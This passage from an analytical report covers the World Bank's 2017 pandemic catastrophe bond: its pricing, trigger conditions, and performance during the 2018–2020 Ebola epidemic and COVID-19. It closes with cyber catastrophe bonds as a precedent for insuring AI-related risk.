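| Largest loss from a coronavirus | 16.67% of principal | 100% of principal |
| Coupon | Six-month LIBOR + 6.50% | Six-month LIBOR + 11.10% |
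| Risk margin | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Chance of any payout per year | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Expected loss per year | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Multiple | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Scheduled maturity | 15 July 2020 | 15 July 2020 |
| Bought by catastrophe bond funds | 61.7% | 35.3% |
| Bought by pension funds | 14.4% | 42.1% |
| Bought by other asset managers | 20.6% | 16.3% |
| Bought by endowments | 3.3% | 6.3% |

Class A was mainly influenza insurance. Investors would lose about 73% of their principal in an average payout (the expected loss divided by the chance of a payout). They could lose only 16.67% to a coronavirus, so coronaviruses made up at most about a third of the modelled payouts and a tenth of the expected loss. Class B covered regional epidemics like the one in West Africa. If the years were independent, the chance of at least one payout over three years was about 14% for Class A and 26% for Class B.

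These probabilities came from simulated outbreaks. AIR Worldwide's *AIR Pandemic Model* describes a standard epidemiological model that sorts people into susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed groups, and moves them between places by commuting and air travel. Running it many times produces a catalogue of simulated epidemics, and the share that meets every trigger condition gives the probability of a payout.

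Only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the insurance criteria, according to *Consider inequality*, an article on the effects of the coronavirus written early in the COVID-19 pandemic. That is about one every seven years. The two classes' modelled chances of a payout add up to 14.4% a year, which is also about one every seven years, or slightly less often because a coronavirus could trigger both classes. The match is encouraging, but two outbreaks are weak evidence about a model that covers six groups of viruses.

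The Bank could extend the bonds month by month for up to a year after July 2020. Catastrophe bonds commonly allow this so that the calculation agent can finish assessing an event that began before maturity.

### What the cover cost

The coupons in the table are each 0.40 percentage points lower than LIBOR plus the risk margin. (LIBOR was the benchmark rate for lending between banks, which SOFR has since replaced for dollars.) The funding margin that the Bank adds to the benchmark probably explains the gap. It was 0.12% on Jamaica's 2026 bond but appears to have been negative on the pandemic bonds:

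Class A coupon = LIBOR − 0.40% + 6.90% = LIBOR + 6.50%

Class B coupon = LIBOR − 0.40% + 11.50% = LIBOR + 11.10%

A triple-A borrower could plausibly raise money at slightly below LIBOR, and the total premium supports this reading. If the swaps carried the same risk margins as the bonds, three years of cover would cost $108.7 million at margins of 6.9% and 11.5%, or $103.6 million at 6.50% and 11.10%. Donors paid $107.2 million, which is closer to the higher figure.

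LIBOR rose from 1.45% in August 2017 to 2.90% in December 2018, according to the coupon history in Manathunga and Deng's *Pricing Pandemic Bonds under Hull–White & Stochastic Logistic Growth Model* (2023). Class A holders therefore earned about 8% to 9.4% a year over that period, and Class B holders about 12.6% to 14%.

These coupons were not high for the risk, although they attracted much criticism. Class A paid 1.9 times its expected loss and Class B 1.5 times, while Jamaica's three hurricane bonds paid between 2.7 and 4.7 times. One would expect the pandemic bond to pay the higher multiple, because investors had decades of experience with hurricane models and none with a pandemic bond. If AIR had underestimated Class B's expected loss by a third, investors would have earned nothing extra for bearing the risk.

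Investors still wanted the bonds. The Bank first aimed to sell at least $75 million of Class A and $25 million of Class B, and sold more than three times that total. The margin fell from an initial range of 7.25% to 8% down to 6.9% on Class A, and from 12.25% to 13% down to 11.5% on Class B. Even at these lower margins, investors oversubscribed the sale by 200%, according to the Bank.

One reason is that a disease bond adds a lot of diversification to a fund full of hurricane bonds. Capital was also plentiful in 2017, when margins across the market were as low as they are in late 2026. The multiple also understates how generous the bonds were, because multiples tend to fall as the expected loss rises. After subtracting the expected loss, Class A paid 3.3 percentage points more than the money market and Class B paid 3.8 more. On the same measure, the average catastrophe bond in August 2026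 paid about 2.6 points more, and Jamaica's newest bond paid 4.3 more.

At these margins, the donors paid a premium of about $36 million a year for an average annual payout of about $21 million, or $1.69 for each dollar they could expect the PEF to receive. The final rate, 8.5% of the amount covered, was cheaper than the Bank had planned. Before the sale, it had expected premiums of $55 million to $65 million a year for $500 million of cover, according to Stein and Sridhar, or 11% to 13%.

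Even a fairly priced bond may not be worth buying. Germany and Japan can borrow more cheaply than most private investors, so Stein and Sridhar ask why the two governments should pay investors for money they could raise themselves. Olga Jonas, an economist who spent more than three decades at the Bank, said in Insurance Journal that IDA already had billions of dollars it could use in an emergency. The argument for the bond is that governments able to borrow in 2014 still took months to act, whereas bond investors hand over their money before an outbreak begins. This is an advantage only if the trigger releases the money sooner than governments would provide it.

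### The conditions for a coronavirus

The PEF's prospectus was 386 pages long, and its conditions differed by disease. The table shows the conditions for a coronavirus. Its figures come from the World Bank's fact sheet, except the Class A death threshold, which comes from Next Finance.

| Condition | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the outbreak began | At least 12 weeks | At least 12 weeks |
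| Cases, counted on a rolling basis | At least 250 | At least 250 |
| Confirmed deaths | At least 2,500 | At least 250 |
| Spread across borders | At least 20 deaths in each of two countries | At least 20 deaths in each of two countries |
| Confirmation ratio | Confirmed cases above 20% of all cases | Confirmed cases above 20% of all cases |
| Growth | Exponential growth in total cases | Exponential growth in total cases |

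In March 2020 the World Bank clarified that the disease also had to affect at least one country that borrows from the Bank, as reported in Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond*. All the conditions had to hold at once.

The case threshold was easy to meet. Any coronavirus that had killed 250 people would almost certainly have infected more than 250, although a rolling count could exclude an outbreak that had largely ended. The main test of an outbreak's size was therefore the number of deaths, which lag infections.

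Deaths counted if they occurred in countries that borrow from either IDA or the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the World Bank's lending arm for middle-income countries. China borrows from the IBRD, so deaths there could help trigger the bond even though China could not receive any of the money. An epidemic could therefore meet the death threshold before it killed anyone in the countries the PEF covered.

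The rule on spread had the opposite effect, because a virus that killed 5,000 people in one country and 19 in the next would not trigger a payout. Insurance Journal reports that investors studying a similar rule for Ebola asked whether a death would count if someone carried the body across the border.

The confirmation ratio protected investors against a count made up mostly of suspected cases. Suppose a country reports 1,000 cases and its only laboratory can test 150 of them. Even if every test is positive, only 15% of cases are confirmed, and the condition fails. The same outbreak would meet the condition if the country had a second laboratory. The countries most in need of the PEF were the most likely to have this problem, though the ratio covered the whole outbreak, so good testing elsewhere could make up for it.

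Once all the conditions held, the payout for a coronavirus came in two steps. At 250 deaths, Class B paid its full $150 million, including the swaps. At 2,500 deaths, Class A added 16.67% of its $275 million, or about $45.8 million. The insurance window could therefore pay at most $195.84 million for any coronavirus, less than half of its $425 million.

### How AIR Worldwide tested for growth

The contract required exponential growth in the combined cases of all IDA and IBRD countries. Growth is exponential if each week's new cases exceed the last week's by a similar proportion, for example 100 cases, then 150, then 225. An outbreak that added a steady 100 cases a week would not meet this condition.

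AIR used the case numbers that WHO published. To decide whether a week met the condition, it used data from that week and the next, and issued a report three days after the second week ended. If the result was negative, AIR repeated the calculation with later data for as long as the other conditions held. *The future of pandemic financing* (Meenan, 2020) describes the test as checking whether newly reported cases accelerated over a 12-week period, with two more weeks for the calculation. AIR also had to clean and smooth the figures, because early case reports fluctuate as countries find backlogs or change their definitions.

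Combining case counts from all the countries could hide growth in the poorest ones. For example, if weekly cases fell from 3,000 to 1,000 in one large middle-income country and rose from 500 to 1,500 across 50 poor countries in the same week, the combined total would fall from 3,500 to 2,500. Growth would be negative even though cases had tripled in the places that the PEF exists to help.

The calculation also added to the wait. WHO dated the start of the COVID-19 outbreak to 31 December 2019, so the 12 weeks ended in late March. AIR's first growth assessment then ran until 6 April, and Euromoney worked out that AIR could report a trigger no earlier than 9 April, 100 days after the outbreak began. No coronavirus could have triggered the bond much sooner, however many people it killed or countries it reached. After AIR's report, the swaps paid within about five business days, but the bonds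 normally paid on their monthly interest date, which could add several weeks.

Madhav and colleagues write that outsiders could not quickly reproduce the growth test because it lacked accessible data and documentation of its method. Investors and recipients could count the deaths in WHO's daily reports, but they had to wait for AIR to tell them whether growth was positive. Investors in Jamaica's hurricane bond needed only a map of the boxes and the storm's published pressure to check the result.

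### Ebola and influenza

For Ebola, which only Class B covered, the payout rose in steps with the number of confirmed deaths. Artemis tracked these steps during the epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. By December 2018, deaths had passed the threshold for a 30% payout. In June 2019, with almost 1,400 confirmed deaths, the payout would have been 60%.

| Step | From the bonds | From bonds and swaps together |
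|---|---|---|
| 30% | $28.5 million | $45 million |
| 60% | $57 million | $90 million |

The last column assumes that the swaps followed the same steps, as they did for coronaviruses. Before any of this money was released, the epidemic also had to kill at least 20 people in each of two countries within a set period and pass a growth test.

The Bank had earlier described a faster payout in a planning example that Stein and Sridhar summarise. In it, Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia together report more than 250 Ebola cases, an increase of over 90%. AIR confirms that the outbreak has reached a threshold, and $140 million is available from the two windows the next day. The example begins with reported cases, whereas the bond's payout steps depended on confirmed deaths. An Ebola outbreak reaches 250 deaths well after it reaches 250 cases, and by then it is harder to contain.

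Influenza had a separate test, which required at least 5,000 confirmed infections within a rolling 42-day period. This made some sense because influenza can spread around the world in weeks, and waiting for thousands of deaths would use up most of the time available to respond.

### Why the trigger had so many conditions

Some of the conditions followed from the purpose of the PEF. Madhav and colleagues stress that its designers meant the insurance to cover epidemics in several countries and the cash window to cover a long epidemic within one country. The contract therefore required 20 deaths in a second country. Lowering that threshold to 10 would not have satisfied critics who disagree with the designers' choice, because the insurance would still have excluded an epidemic within one country.

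The 12-week wait probably had more to do with data. Meenan suggests it was a compromise between speed and stability, because case reports become more reliable as an outbreak goes on. AIR's simulations of coronavirus outbreaks may also have influenced its length. The Bank says it chose the triggers in close coordination with WHO, using historical data on each disease.

The thresholds reflected the "affordability and risk appetite of investors and reinsurers" as well as the epidemiology, according to a Bank document quoted by Stein and Sridhar. A working group of the Bank, WHO, AIR, Swiss Re and Munich Re developed them. The two reinsurers were also potential investors and later took on the swaps, so they had a financial interest in conditions that were hard to meet. Jonas goes further, saying that the triggers "had to be late" and complex so that the bond would seldom pay out.

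The growth test is the hardest condition to explain, and Meenan offers possible reasons for it. It showed whether an outbreak was getting worse, which helped direct money to the stage the PEF was meant to finance. It also made a payout less likely, which lowered the premium. He doubts that investors asked for the test, because nobody had sold a pandemic bond before and they would not have expected one. If anything, he argues, it made the bond harder to understand and gave investors a reason to charge more.

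Madhav and colleagues give investors' concerns more weight in explaining the test. They think it may have served as evidence that an epidemic was still getting worse, so the money would still be useful when it arrived. They also suspect the designers wanted to reassure investors who feared that an unfamiliar bond would pay out too often.

The sale fits Meenan's view better, though not conclusively, because buyers were only offered a bond with the growth test. Dirk Schmelzer of Plenum Investments, which bought some of the bonds, told Insurance Journal that the definitions and reporting were "very complex" and that investors had never studied how WHO responds to outbreaks. Demand still far exceeded supply and the margins fell during the sale, so the Bank could probably have sold a bond with an easier trigger.

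Removing the growth test would have cost the donors more. Suppose it had raised the expected loss of Class B from 7.74% to 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration. At the same multiple of expected loss, the risk margin would have risen from 11.5% to 14.9%. On $150 million of cover, the donors would have paid an extra $5 million a year, or about 14% more for the whole insurance window.

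## What happened to the pandemic bond in Ebola and COVID-19

Investors collected interest on the pandemic bond for almost three years before they lost any money. In that time, an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) killed more than 2,000 people without triggering a payout. COVID-19 triggered one in April 2020, more than five weeks after WHO declared a pandemic.

### The Ebola epidemic of 2018–2020

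The Ebola epidemic began in the eastern DRC in August 2018 and ended in June 2020, with 3,470 recorded cases and 2,287 deaths (WHO, 2020). By June 2019, the number of confirmed deaths was already high enough for a 60% payout from Class B, worth $90 million including the swaps.

The contract also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. On 11 June 2019, Uganda's health ministry declared an outbreak whose first patient, a five-year-old, had recently been in the DRC. By mid-July, three people in Uganda had caught the disease and all had died, according to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in Uganda* (2019). Madhav and colleagues count four deaths in Uganda, 16 short of the threshold, so the insurance window paid nothing.

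The Center for Global Development, a think tank, suggested in April 2020 that more people might have died in Uganda than the records show. But reaching 20 deaths would have required 16 unrecorded ones, which is a lot to miss. In response to three known cases, Ugandan health teams had vaccinated 1,507 people, including 747 contacts of contacts, and a search that wide would probably have found another cluster. Even 20 deaths might not have triggered a payout, because the number of new cases also had to pass a growth test.

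The DRC did get money from the PEF's cash window. According to the World Bank, the window paid $11.4 million in 2018 for an earlier Ebola outbreak there and $50 million in 2019 for the larger one, or $61.4 million in all. The $50 million came as $20 million and then another $30 million, which Insurance Insider ILS reported in *World Bank PEF approves $20m for Ebola outbreak* and *World Bank's PEF pays out additional $30mn for Ebola crisis*.

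Madhav and colleagues regard the cash window as an effective part of the PEF, and its money reached WHO and UNICEF within days of each approval. The approvals took longer. Deaths passed the first payout step in December 2018, but the steering body released nothing for this outbreak until the following year. A trigger based on deaths alone might have released $45 million before the steering body released its first $20 million.

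### Was the bond designed to fail?

In *Pandemic bonds*, published in *Nature*, Jonas (2019) called the scheme "designed to fail in Ebola" and argued that it had taken money that could have gone to the DRC. She reasoned that the designers could attract investors only by making a payout less likely, an argument quoted in GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*. *The devil's in the detail* recounts how she contrasted the $75.5 million in premiums already paid to bondholders with the $31 million that had reached outbreak responders.

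That comparison overstates the imbalance. The bonds' margins over LIBOR came to $25.2 million a year, or $75.5 million over three years, but Jonas was writing after only two. She seems to have compared premiums for the full term with payouts to date. The $31 million came from the cash window, which had separate funding, and the second payment of 2019 roughly doubled that total. In those two years, bondholders had received about $50 million and the insurance they provided had paid nothing, which is normal for insurance before a claim.

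A payout was also not especially unlikely by the standards of catastrophe bonds. Class B had a modelled 9.44% chance of paying each year, four times that of Jamaica's 2024 hurricane bond, and it did pay in its third year. Jonas's argument is stronger for Ebola, because the designers had excluded any epidemic that stayed in one country, however many people it killed.

Madhav and colleagues reply that the insurance was meant for epidemics in several countries, so the argument in 2019 should have been about the event definition, not the details of the trigger. This defends the people who drafted the trigger, but not those who decided what it should cover or described it to the public. According to Insurance Journal, a World Bank video had claimed that the PEF could have saved thousands of lives in 2014. Few viewers could have guessed that the insurance would not pay out for 2,000 deaths in a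 single country.

The Bank's defence of the PEF fits poorly with the two-country rule. Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In on Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out* reported in August 2019 that Mukesh Chawla, the Bank's senior adviser for pandemic financing, said the PEF filled a gap between the initial outbreak and the arrival of large-scale relief. The DRC was in that gap whether or not the virus had crossed a border. Because Uganda contained the virus, the rule also kept insurance money from the DRC, where the epidemic was still spreading.

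The same rule would have applied to a much larger Ebola epidemic in 2026, caused by the Bundibugyo strain, which belongs to the virus family that Class B covered. By 17 November it had killed more than 5,400 people in the DRC, according to WHO (2026). Outside the DRC, WHO (2026) had recorded two deaths in Uganda by 12 August, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) listed one in Kenya by 20 October. On those counts, the old insurance window would have paid nothing, even though the epidemic had killed more than twice as many people as the one in 2018–2020.

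### How COVID-19 met the conditions

Under the bond's terms, the COVID-19 outbreak began on 31 December 2019. By 26 February 2020, China had reported 2,715 deaths, more than either class required. The next day, Iran's government reported its 26th death, passing the threshold of 20 in a second country. However, the contract relied on WHO's figures, and WHO had not yet confirmed the number. The 12-week waiting period ended on 23 March. The only remaining condition was the growth test, which used the combined cases of all countries that borrowed from the World Bank.

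In its first report, on 9 April, the calculation agent AIR Worldwide found that case growth had not been exponential. Gulf Times noted that more than 100,000 people had died of COVID-19 by then. According to Artemis' *World Bank pandemic cat bonds & swaps not triggered for payout yet*, a weeks-long fall in new cases in China had outweighed the rise in other borrowing countries. DBRS Morningstar predicted in *Growth Rate of Eligible Coronavirus Cases Is the Last Hurdle* that the bond would pass the test only in late May, once most of China's early cases had dropped out of the 12-week calculation.

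AIR repeated the calculation with one more week of data. Its second report, dated 16 April, used case numbers up to 13 April and this time found that growth had met the condition, from 31 March. DBRS Morningstar had expected that meeting the condition would require data up to 18 May. This five-week error lends some support to the complaint that outsiders could not reproduce the growth test.

Euromoney's *Pandemic bond trigger failure shows flaws of relying on reporting* blamed the failure of the first test on a design that depended on poor countries to report their cases. Better reporting would have helped, because more confirmed cases in Africa and South Asia would have offset some of the fall in China. But the poorest countries reported so few cases that the fall in China probably mattered more. When the conditions were met, countries eligible for PEF money had 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of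 the world total. DBRS Morningstar pointed to Iran, Brazil, Turkey, Russia and Ecuador as the places where cases were rising fast. All five were middle-income borrowers that could not receive any of the payout.

During the COVID-19 outbreak, the bond's payout conditions almost failed to hold at the same time. Cases in China grew rapidly at the start of 2020, when no other country had 20 deaths. By the time Iran reached 20 deaths, growth in China had slowed. The bond paid out because new epidemics in other middle-income countries made up for the slowdown in China.

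### Where the time went

The last of the money reached the recipient countries on 30 September 2020, nine months after the outbreak began. The table shows which condition or step was still outstanding during each part of those 274 days.

| Period in 2019–2020 | Days | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December to 27 February | 58 | No second country had 20 deaths |
| 27 February to 23 March | 25 | The 12-week wait |
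| 23 March to 31 March | 8 | Growth was too low in the first week AIR tested |
| 31 March to 16 April | 16 | AIR needed two weeks of data and time to calculate |
| 16 April to 15 May | 29 | The bonds paid on their monthly interest date |
| 15 May to 30 September | 138 | Transfers to 64 countries |

Removing one condition might have saved fewer days than its row shows. Without the 12-week wait, AIR could have begun testing for growth around the end of February, but cases in China were already falling, so the outbreak might have failed the test for several weeks. Without the growth test, AIR could have confirmed the trigger within a few days of 23 March, about three weeks sooner than it did. Removing both conditions would have allowed a payout in early March, more than six weeks sooner.

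According to the payment dates in the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, the swaps paid $63.34 million on 24 April, eight days after AIR's report, but the bonds did not pay their $132.51 million until 15 May. If the contract had let the bonds pay as quickly as the swaps, two-thirds of the money would have arrived three weeks earlier, with no added basis risk. Investors would have had little reason to object, since they had already lost the principal.

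The longest delay, 167 of the 274 days, came after AIR's report and had nothing to do with the trigger. On 27 April, the steering body divided the payout among 64 countries by population and reported cases, with extra weight for fragile and conflict-affected states. Each country received between $1 million and $15 million, with an average of about $3.1 million. The Bank expected to start paying in early May, so some countries probably had their money months before the end of September.

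Jamaica received its hurricane payout 34 days after landfall, but that was one payment to one government. The PEF had to divide its money among 64 governments and seven international organisations, and it settled the shares only after the bond had triggered. Madhav and colleagues want future facilities to be more open about how they will divide the money. According to *The devil's in the detail*, the Centre for Disaster Protection drew a similar lesson, that somebody must plan how the money will reach the people who need it as well as raise it.

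Whether the payout came too late depends on which countries' epidemics are considered. In *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m*, Artemis defended the timing on the grounds that the poorest countries had less than 1% of reported cases when the last condition was met. Some experts thought borrowing countries were four to six weeks behind the places with the worst outbreaks, which would mean the money was on its way just as those countries began to need it.

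This defence has two problems. First, countries that could test few people would have reported few cases, so the true epidemics were larger than 0.62% suggests. Second, early money is most useful before a country has any cases, but the PEF paid only for countries that had already reported some. *The devil's in the detail* summarises a critique by the researcher Zhu, who argued that poor countries could have used such money to keep the virus out and prepare their hospitals, which are fairly cheap measures that lose much of their effect once an epidemic starts.

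The PEF's stated aim was to stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics, and by that standard it was clearly too late. The Center for Global Development cites WHO estimates that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later, and $490 million a month after that. A coronavirus payout could not arrive until after the 14th week, by which time an outbreak like that one would have cost many times more to contain than at the start.

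### What investors lost, and when they knew

COVID-19 triggered the largest payout the contract allowed for a coronavirus. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars, and small differences are due to rounding.

| | Share lost | From bonds | From swaps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 16.67% | 37.51 | 8.34 | 45.84 |
| Class B | 100% | 95.00 | 55.00 | 150.00 |
| Both classes | 46% | 132.51 | 63.34 | 195.84 |

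By the World Bank's figures, more than three-quarters of the payout came from Class B, though Madhav and colleagues attribute all of it to Class A.

Bond prices reflected the loss well before the payout. In the last week of February, buyers were offering an average of 45 to 55 cents on the dollar for Class B, according to Artemis. By 2 March some bids were as low as 5 cents, six weeks before AIR confirmed the trigger and more than ten weeks before the money arrived. Bids for Class A had fallen to between 75 and 80 cents. A coronavirus could cost Class A holders no more than 16.67 cents on the dollar, so anyone who sold at 75 cents gave up more than COVID-19 could have cost them. Buyers for such an unusual bond were probably scarce that week.

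Prices hardly moved when AIR's first report found no trigger. In mid-April Class B was still trading at slightly above 10% of face value and Class A was down about 15%, investors told Insurance Journal (2020). Class B could lose all of its principal and Class A could lose 16.67%. Ignoring the remaining coupons, both prices therefore implied about a 90% chance of a payout, even though the two classes had different buyers and very different terms.

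Investors could therefore judge the outcome well before the contract allowed a payout. The Center for Global Development points out that the Bank did not have to wait for the bond, because when a payout looks inevitable, it can send its own money first and reimburse itself later. The Bank had already committed around $10 billion of new funding to the poorest countries before the bond paid anything, which makes it hard to see why it needed insurance for less than $200 million.

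### Was the cover worth $107 million?

Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the PEF received $195.84 million, a profit of $88.6 million, or $1.83 received per dollar of premium.

Critics often quote Insurance Journal's figure of $96 million for the interest that investors earned before the write-down. This overstates the cost of the insurance, because part of it was ordinary interest on the investors' own money, which the Bank would have paid to any lender. Bondholders as a group lost $36.5 million more than they earned, and Class B bore the loss. Class A holders lost 16.67% of their principal but had received 6.5 percentage points a year above LIBOR for nearly three years, or about 18% in total, so they came out slightly ahead of the money market.

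The profit doesn't show whether the donors were wise to buy the cover. The Center for Global Development notes that winning the lottery doesn't make the ticket a good bet. Under AIR's modelled probabilities, three years of cover would pay out an average of about $64 million, $43 million less than the premiums. Global Health Advocates, a campaign group, added other fees and estimated the gap at $19 million a year, according to *The devil's in the detail*. To break even, the donors would have needed a payout about every four years rather than the modelled seven.

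AIR's probabilities may have been too low, in which case the cover was better value than it looked. The pandemic is only slight evidence of this, since the model already gave Class B a 26% chance of paying out within three years.

The Center for Global Development argues that the World Bank had little reason to pay more for insurance than the expected payout, because it could easily bear the loss itself. The Bank was paying about $36 million a year to protect itself against a cost of about $430 million. Its annual disbursements had changed by more than that in eight of the previous nine years, and one rating agency thought it could double its borrowing without harming its credit rating. Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the Bank, similarly wrote that buying the cover was "like me insuring my toaster" in an email quoted by Insurance Journal.

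This argument assumes that the Bank would have spent the money without being required to. In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, it took months to respond. In 2020 it began responding to COVID-19 before the bond paid out, and it planned to spend $160 billion over 15 months, more than 800 times the payout. An emergency large enough to meet the bond's conditions may also be large enough to make governments act. Automatic payouts would matter more in a regional epidemic that rich countries can ignore, but the bond paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic in the DRC because its trigger conditions were not met.

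One alternative was to put the $107.2 million into the cash window at the start. The steering body could then have sent the DRC the $90 million that the insurance did not pay out in 2019. That would have left only about $17 million for COVID-19, plus whatever else the cash window held. The insurance produced more money in the worst year, as insurance should, but the Bank could borrow that year at interest rates close to zero. Jim Yong Kim, who had launched the PEF as president of the Bank, defended its size to Insurance Journal as "the most we could raise at that time". If donors would have paid for an innovative bond but not for a plain reserve, the fund would have been smaller without the bond.

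The case against the World Bank as a sponsor does not apply to every sponsor. The Center for Global Development still supports parametric insurance for countries and institutions that a disaster could overwhelm. It cites the Caribbean insurance pool, which announced a payout to Haiti within hours of the 2010 earthquake because it could measure the earthquake's magnitude at once. The Center also wants whoever pays the premium to have some power to reduce the risk, so that a lower premium rewards precautions. The pandemic bond lacked this incentive because donors paid the premium while the poorest countries ran the health systems.

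### The second bond that nobody issued

In April 2019, the Bank began looking for a modelling firm to help develop a second version of the PEF. It wanted more donor countries and more flexible payout thresholds. By mid-2020 it had dropped the idea. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that there were "no plans for a PEF 2.0", according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response*. The Bank let the bonds and swaps mature on 15 July 2020 without renewing the cover, and closed the PEF on 30 April 2021.

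GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* called this a pity. It accepts that the payout was late and the trigger too complex, but points to earthquake bonds for Mexico and Peru that had worked better. It also compares the pandemic bond to the European Investment Bank's first climate-themed note in 2007, which met similar criticism before green bonds grew into a market of almost $250 billion a year. Ivo Menzinger of Swiss Re, which had helped design the PEF and sold some of its swaps, told Insurance Journal that "the second time will be better".

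The comparison with green bonds is weak, because an ordinary green bond has no trigger and repays its investors whatever happens. GlobalCapital argues more convincingly that if companies insured themselves against a shock on the scale of COVID-19, the claims would bankrupt the reinsurance industry, and only the much larger pool of institutional investment could absorb them. The pandemic bond did little to test this argument, since $425 million is small even for reinsurers.

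A second version could also have fixed some of the faults without making investors bear more risk, by paying out the bonds as fast as the swaps, agreeing the countries' shares in advance and publishing the growth calculation. Removing the growth test or the two-country rule would have increased investors' risk and raised the premium. Lawyers at Brown Rudnick made the more radical suggestion of dropping the automatic triggers and letting altruistic investors vote on whether to give up their principal. That would leave the recipients dependent on goodwill in an emergency, which was the problem the PEF was supposed to solve.

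The price would probably have risen in any case. Investors had bought the first bond partly because they expected losses from disease to be unrelated to losses on their other holdings, but in March 2020 they lost money on both the bond and shares. Dirk Schmelzer of Plenum Investments, one of the bondholders, told Insurance Journal that his firm would probably have bought a new series if it had excluded COVID-19. With that exclusion, the Bank would have been paying for pandemic insurance that did not cover the pandemic then under way.

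### What replaced the PEF

Most of the money now available for outbreaks comes from grants and loans. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers before and during outbreaks. It has awarded $885 million to 47 projects in 75 countries, according to the World Bank's *Health Emergencies*. Jonas recommended a similar approach in 2019, citing World Bank analyses that put the annual return on basic human and animal health systems in poor countries at 25% to 88%.

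In an emergency, the Bank's Rapid Response Option lets a country redirect money from its existing projects without new approval, and the Crisis Response Window offers additional grants and cheap loans. Neither has a numerical trigger. Gavi (2026) says it has also built tools for emergencies, including its First Response Fund, which can act on a WHO emergency declaration.

Some outbreak insurance still exists. Madhav and colleagues describe a policy that African Risk Capacity, an insurance pool for African governments, offers in Senegal. For Ebola and related viruses, the policy pays based on the number of laboratory-confirmed cases, without requiring deaths or spread to a second country, so it can pay at the start of an outbreak. But early case counts are unreliable, which was one reason the PEF's designers required a 12-week wait.

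The 2026 Ebola epidemic is the first large test of this new system. In late May the Bank was making $243 million available from new and existing sources, according to the World Bank's *Ebola Response* (2026). Africa CDC (2026), the African Union's public health agency, welcomed a separate $220.6 million from the Pandemic Fund, announced after emergency declarations that month. Each sum is larger than the total the PEF's insurance window paid, and neither depended on deaths in a second country. The epidemic still became the largest that the DRC has recorded. The strain has no approved vaccine or treatment and the region is affected by conflict, so a faster payout could have solved only part of the problem.

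## How cyber catastrophe bonds handle a man-made, correlated risk

Cyber insurance covers companies' losses from data theft, ransomware and computer failures. Since 2023, insurers have passed some of this risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Cyber catastrophe bonds are the closest existing precedent for an AI bond, because people cause the losses and one fault can affect thousands of firms at once.

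*Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024), a report for the insurers' research body the Geneva Association, explains why cyber losses are harder to model than hurricane losses. Attackers and defenders learn from each other, so last year's probabilities may not hold next year. Very large cyber losses are too rare to show how bad the worst could be. Firms in different countries and industries also rely on the same cloud providers and software, so an insurer cannot spread the risk by selling policies in many places. All of these problems would apply to an AI model that thousands of firms had built into their work.

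Some features of computer systems limit cyber losses. The large cloud providers run their regions differently, so a failure in one country is less likely to spread to another. Firms can also restore most systems and data after an attack. Nothing similar would limit the loss if an AI system caused deaths.

### From private deals to a $300 million bond

Insurers pass on about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, compared with 10% to 15% in older lines such as property, and ten reinsurers provide more than 80% of cyber reinsurance capacity. This dependence gave insurers good reason to look for capital elsewhere.

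Beazley, a London insurer, sold the first cyber catastrophe bond privately to a few investors in January 2023. In November and December, four insurers and reinsurers sold bonds under Rule 144A, a US rule that lets large institutions trade securities among themselves without public registration. Some catastrophe bond funds are only allowed to buy tradable securities, so this format reached more investors. The table combines Pain's list of deals with later deals listed by Artemis.

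| Date | Sponsor and bond | Size | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2023 | Beazley, Cairney (private) | $81.5 million | Indemnity |
| November 2023 | AXIS, Long Walk Re | $75 million | Indemnity |
| December 2023 | Chubb, East Lane Re VII | $150 million | Indemnity |
| December 2023 | Beazley, PoleStar Re | $140 million | Indemnity |
| December 2023 | Swiss Re, Matterhorn Re | $50 million | Industry loss |
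| April 2024 | Hannover Re, Cumulus Re (private) | $13.75 million | Parametric |
| May 2024 | Beazley, PoleStar Re | $160 million | Indemnity |
| September 2024 | Beazley, PoleStar Re | $210 million | Indemnity |
| 2025 | Hannover Re, Cumulus Re (private) | $20 million | Parametric |
| December 2025 | Beazley, PoleStar Re | $300 million | Indemnity |
| December 2025 | Chubb, East Lane Re VII | $150 million | Indemnity |
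| March 2026 | Hannover Re, Cumulus Re (private) | $35 million | Parametric |

Bonds with indemnity triggers, which pay according to the sponsor's own losses, raised about 91% of the money in cyber catastrophe bonds. Bonds with parametric triggers, which pay according to measurements of the event, raised 5%. Beazley wanted cover that closely matched its ordinary reinsurance. Basis risk, the risk that the payout doesn't match the sponsor's loss, can also affect a sponsor's accounts, credit rating and regulatory capital.

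Tradable cyber catastrophe bonds outstanding grew from $785 million at the end of 2024 to $1.235 billion a year later, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best reported in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. The market then shrank. If the four bonds issued in late 2023 all ended after their two-year terms, about $820 million remained by the autumn of 2026, or 1.2% of all catastrophe bonds.

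Nobody issued a new tradable cyber bond in the first eight months of 2026. Brittany Baker of CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, said in Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) that sponsors were offering fewer bonds than investors wanted because traditional reinsurance had become cheap. On 23 November, Beazley began marketing a fifth tradable bond, with a target of $200 million or more (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*).

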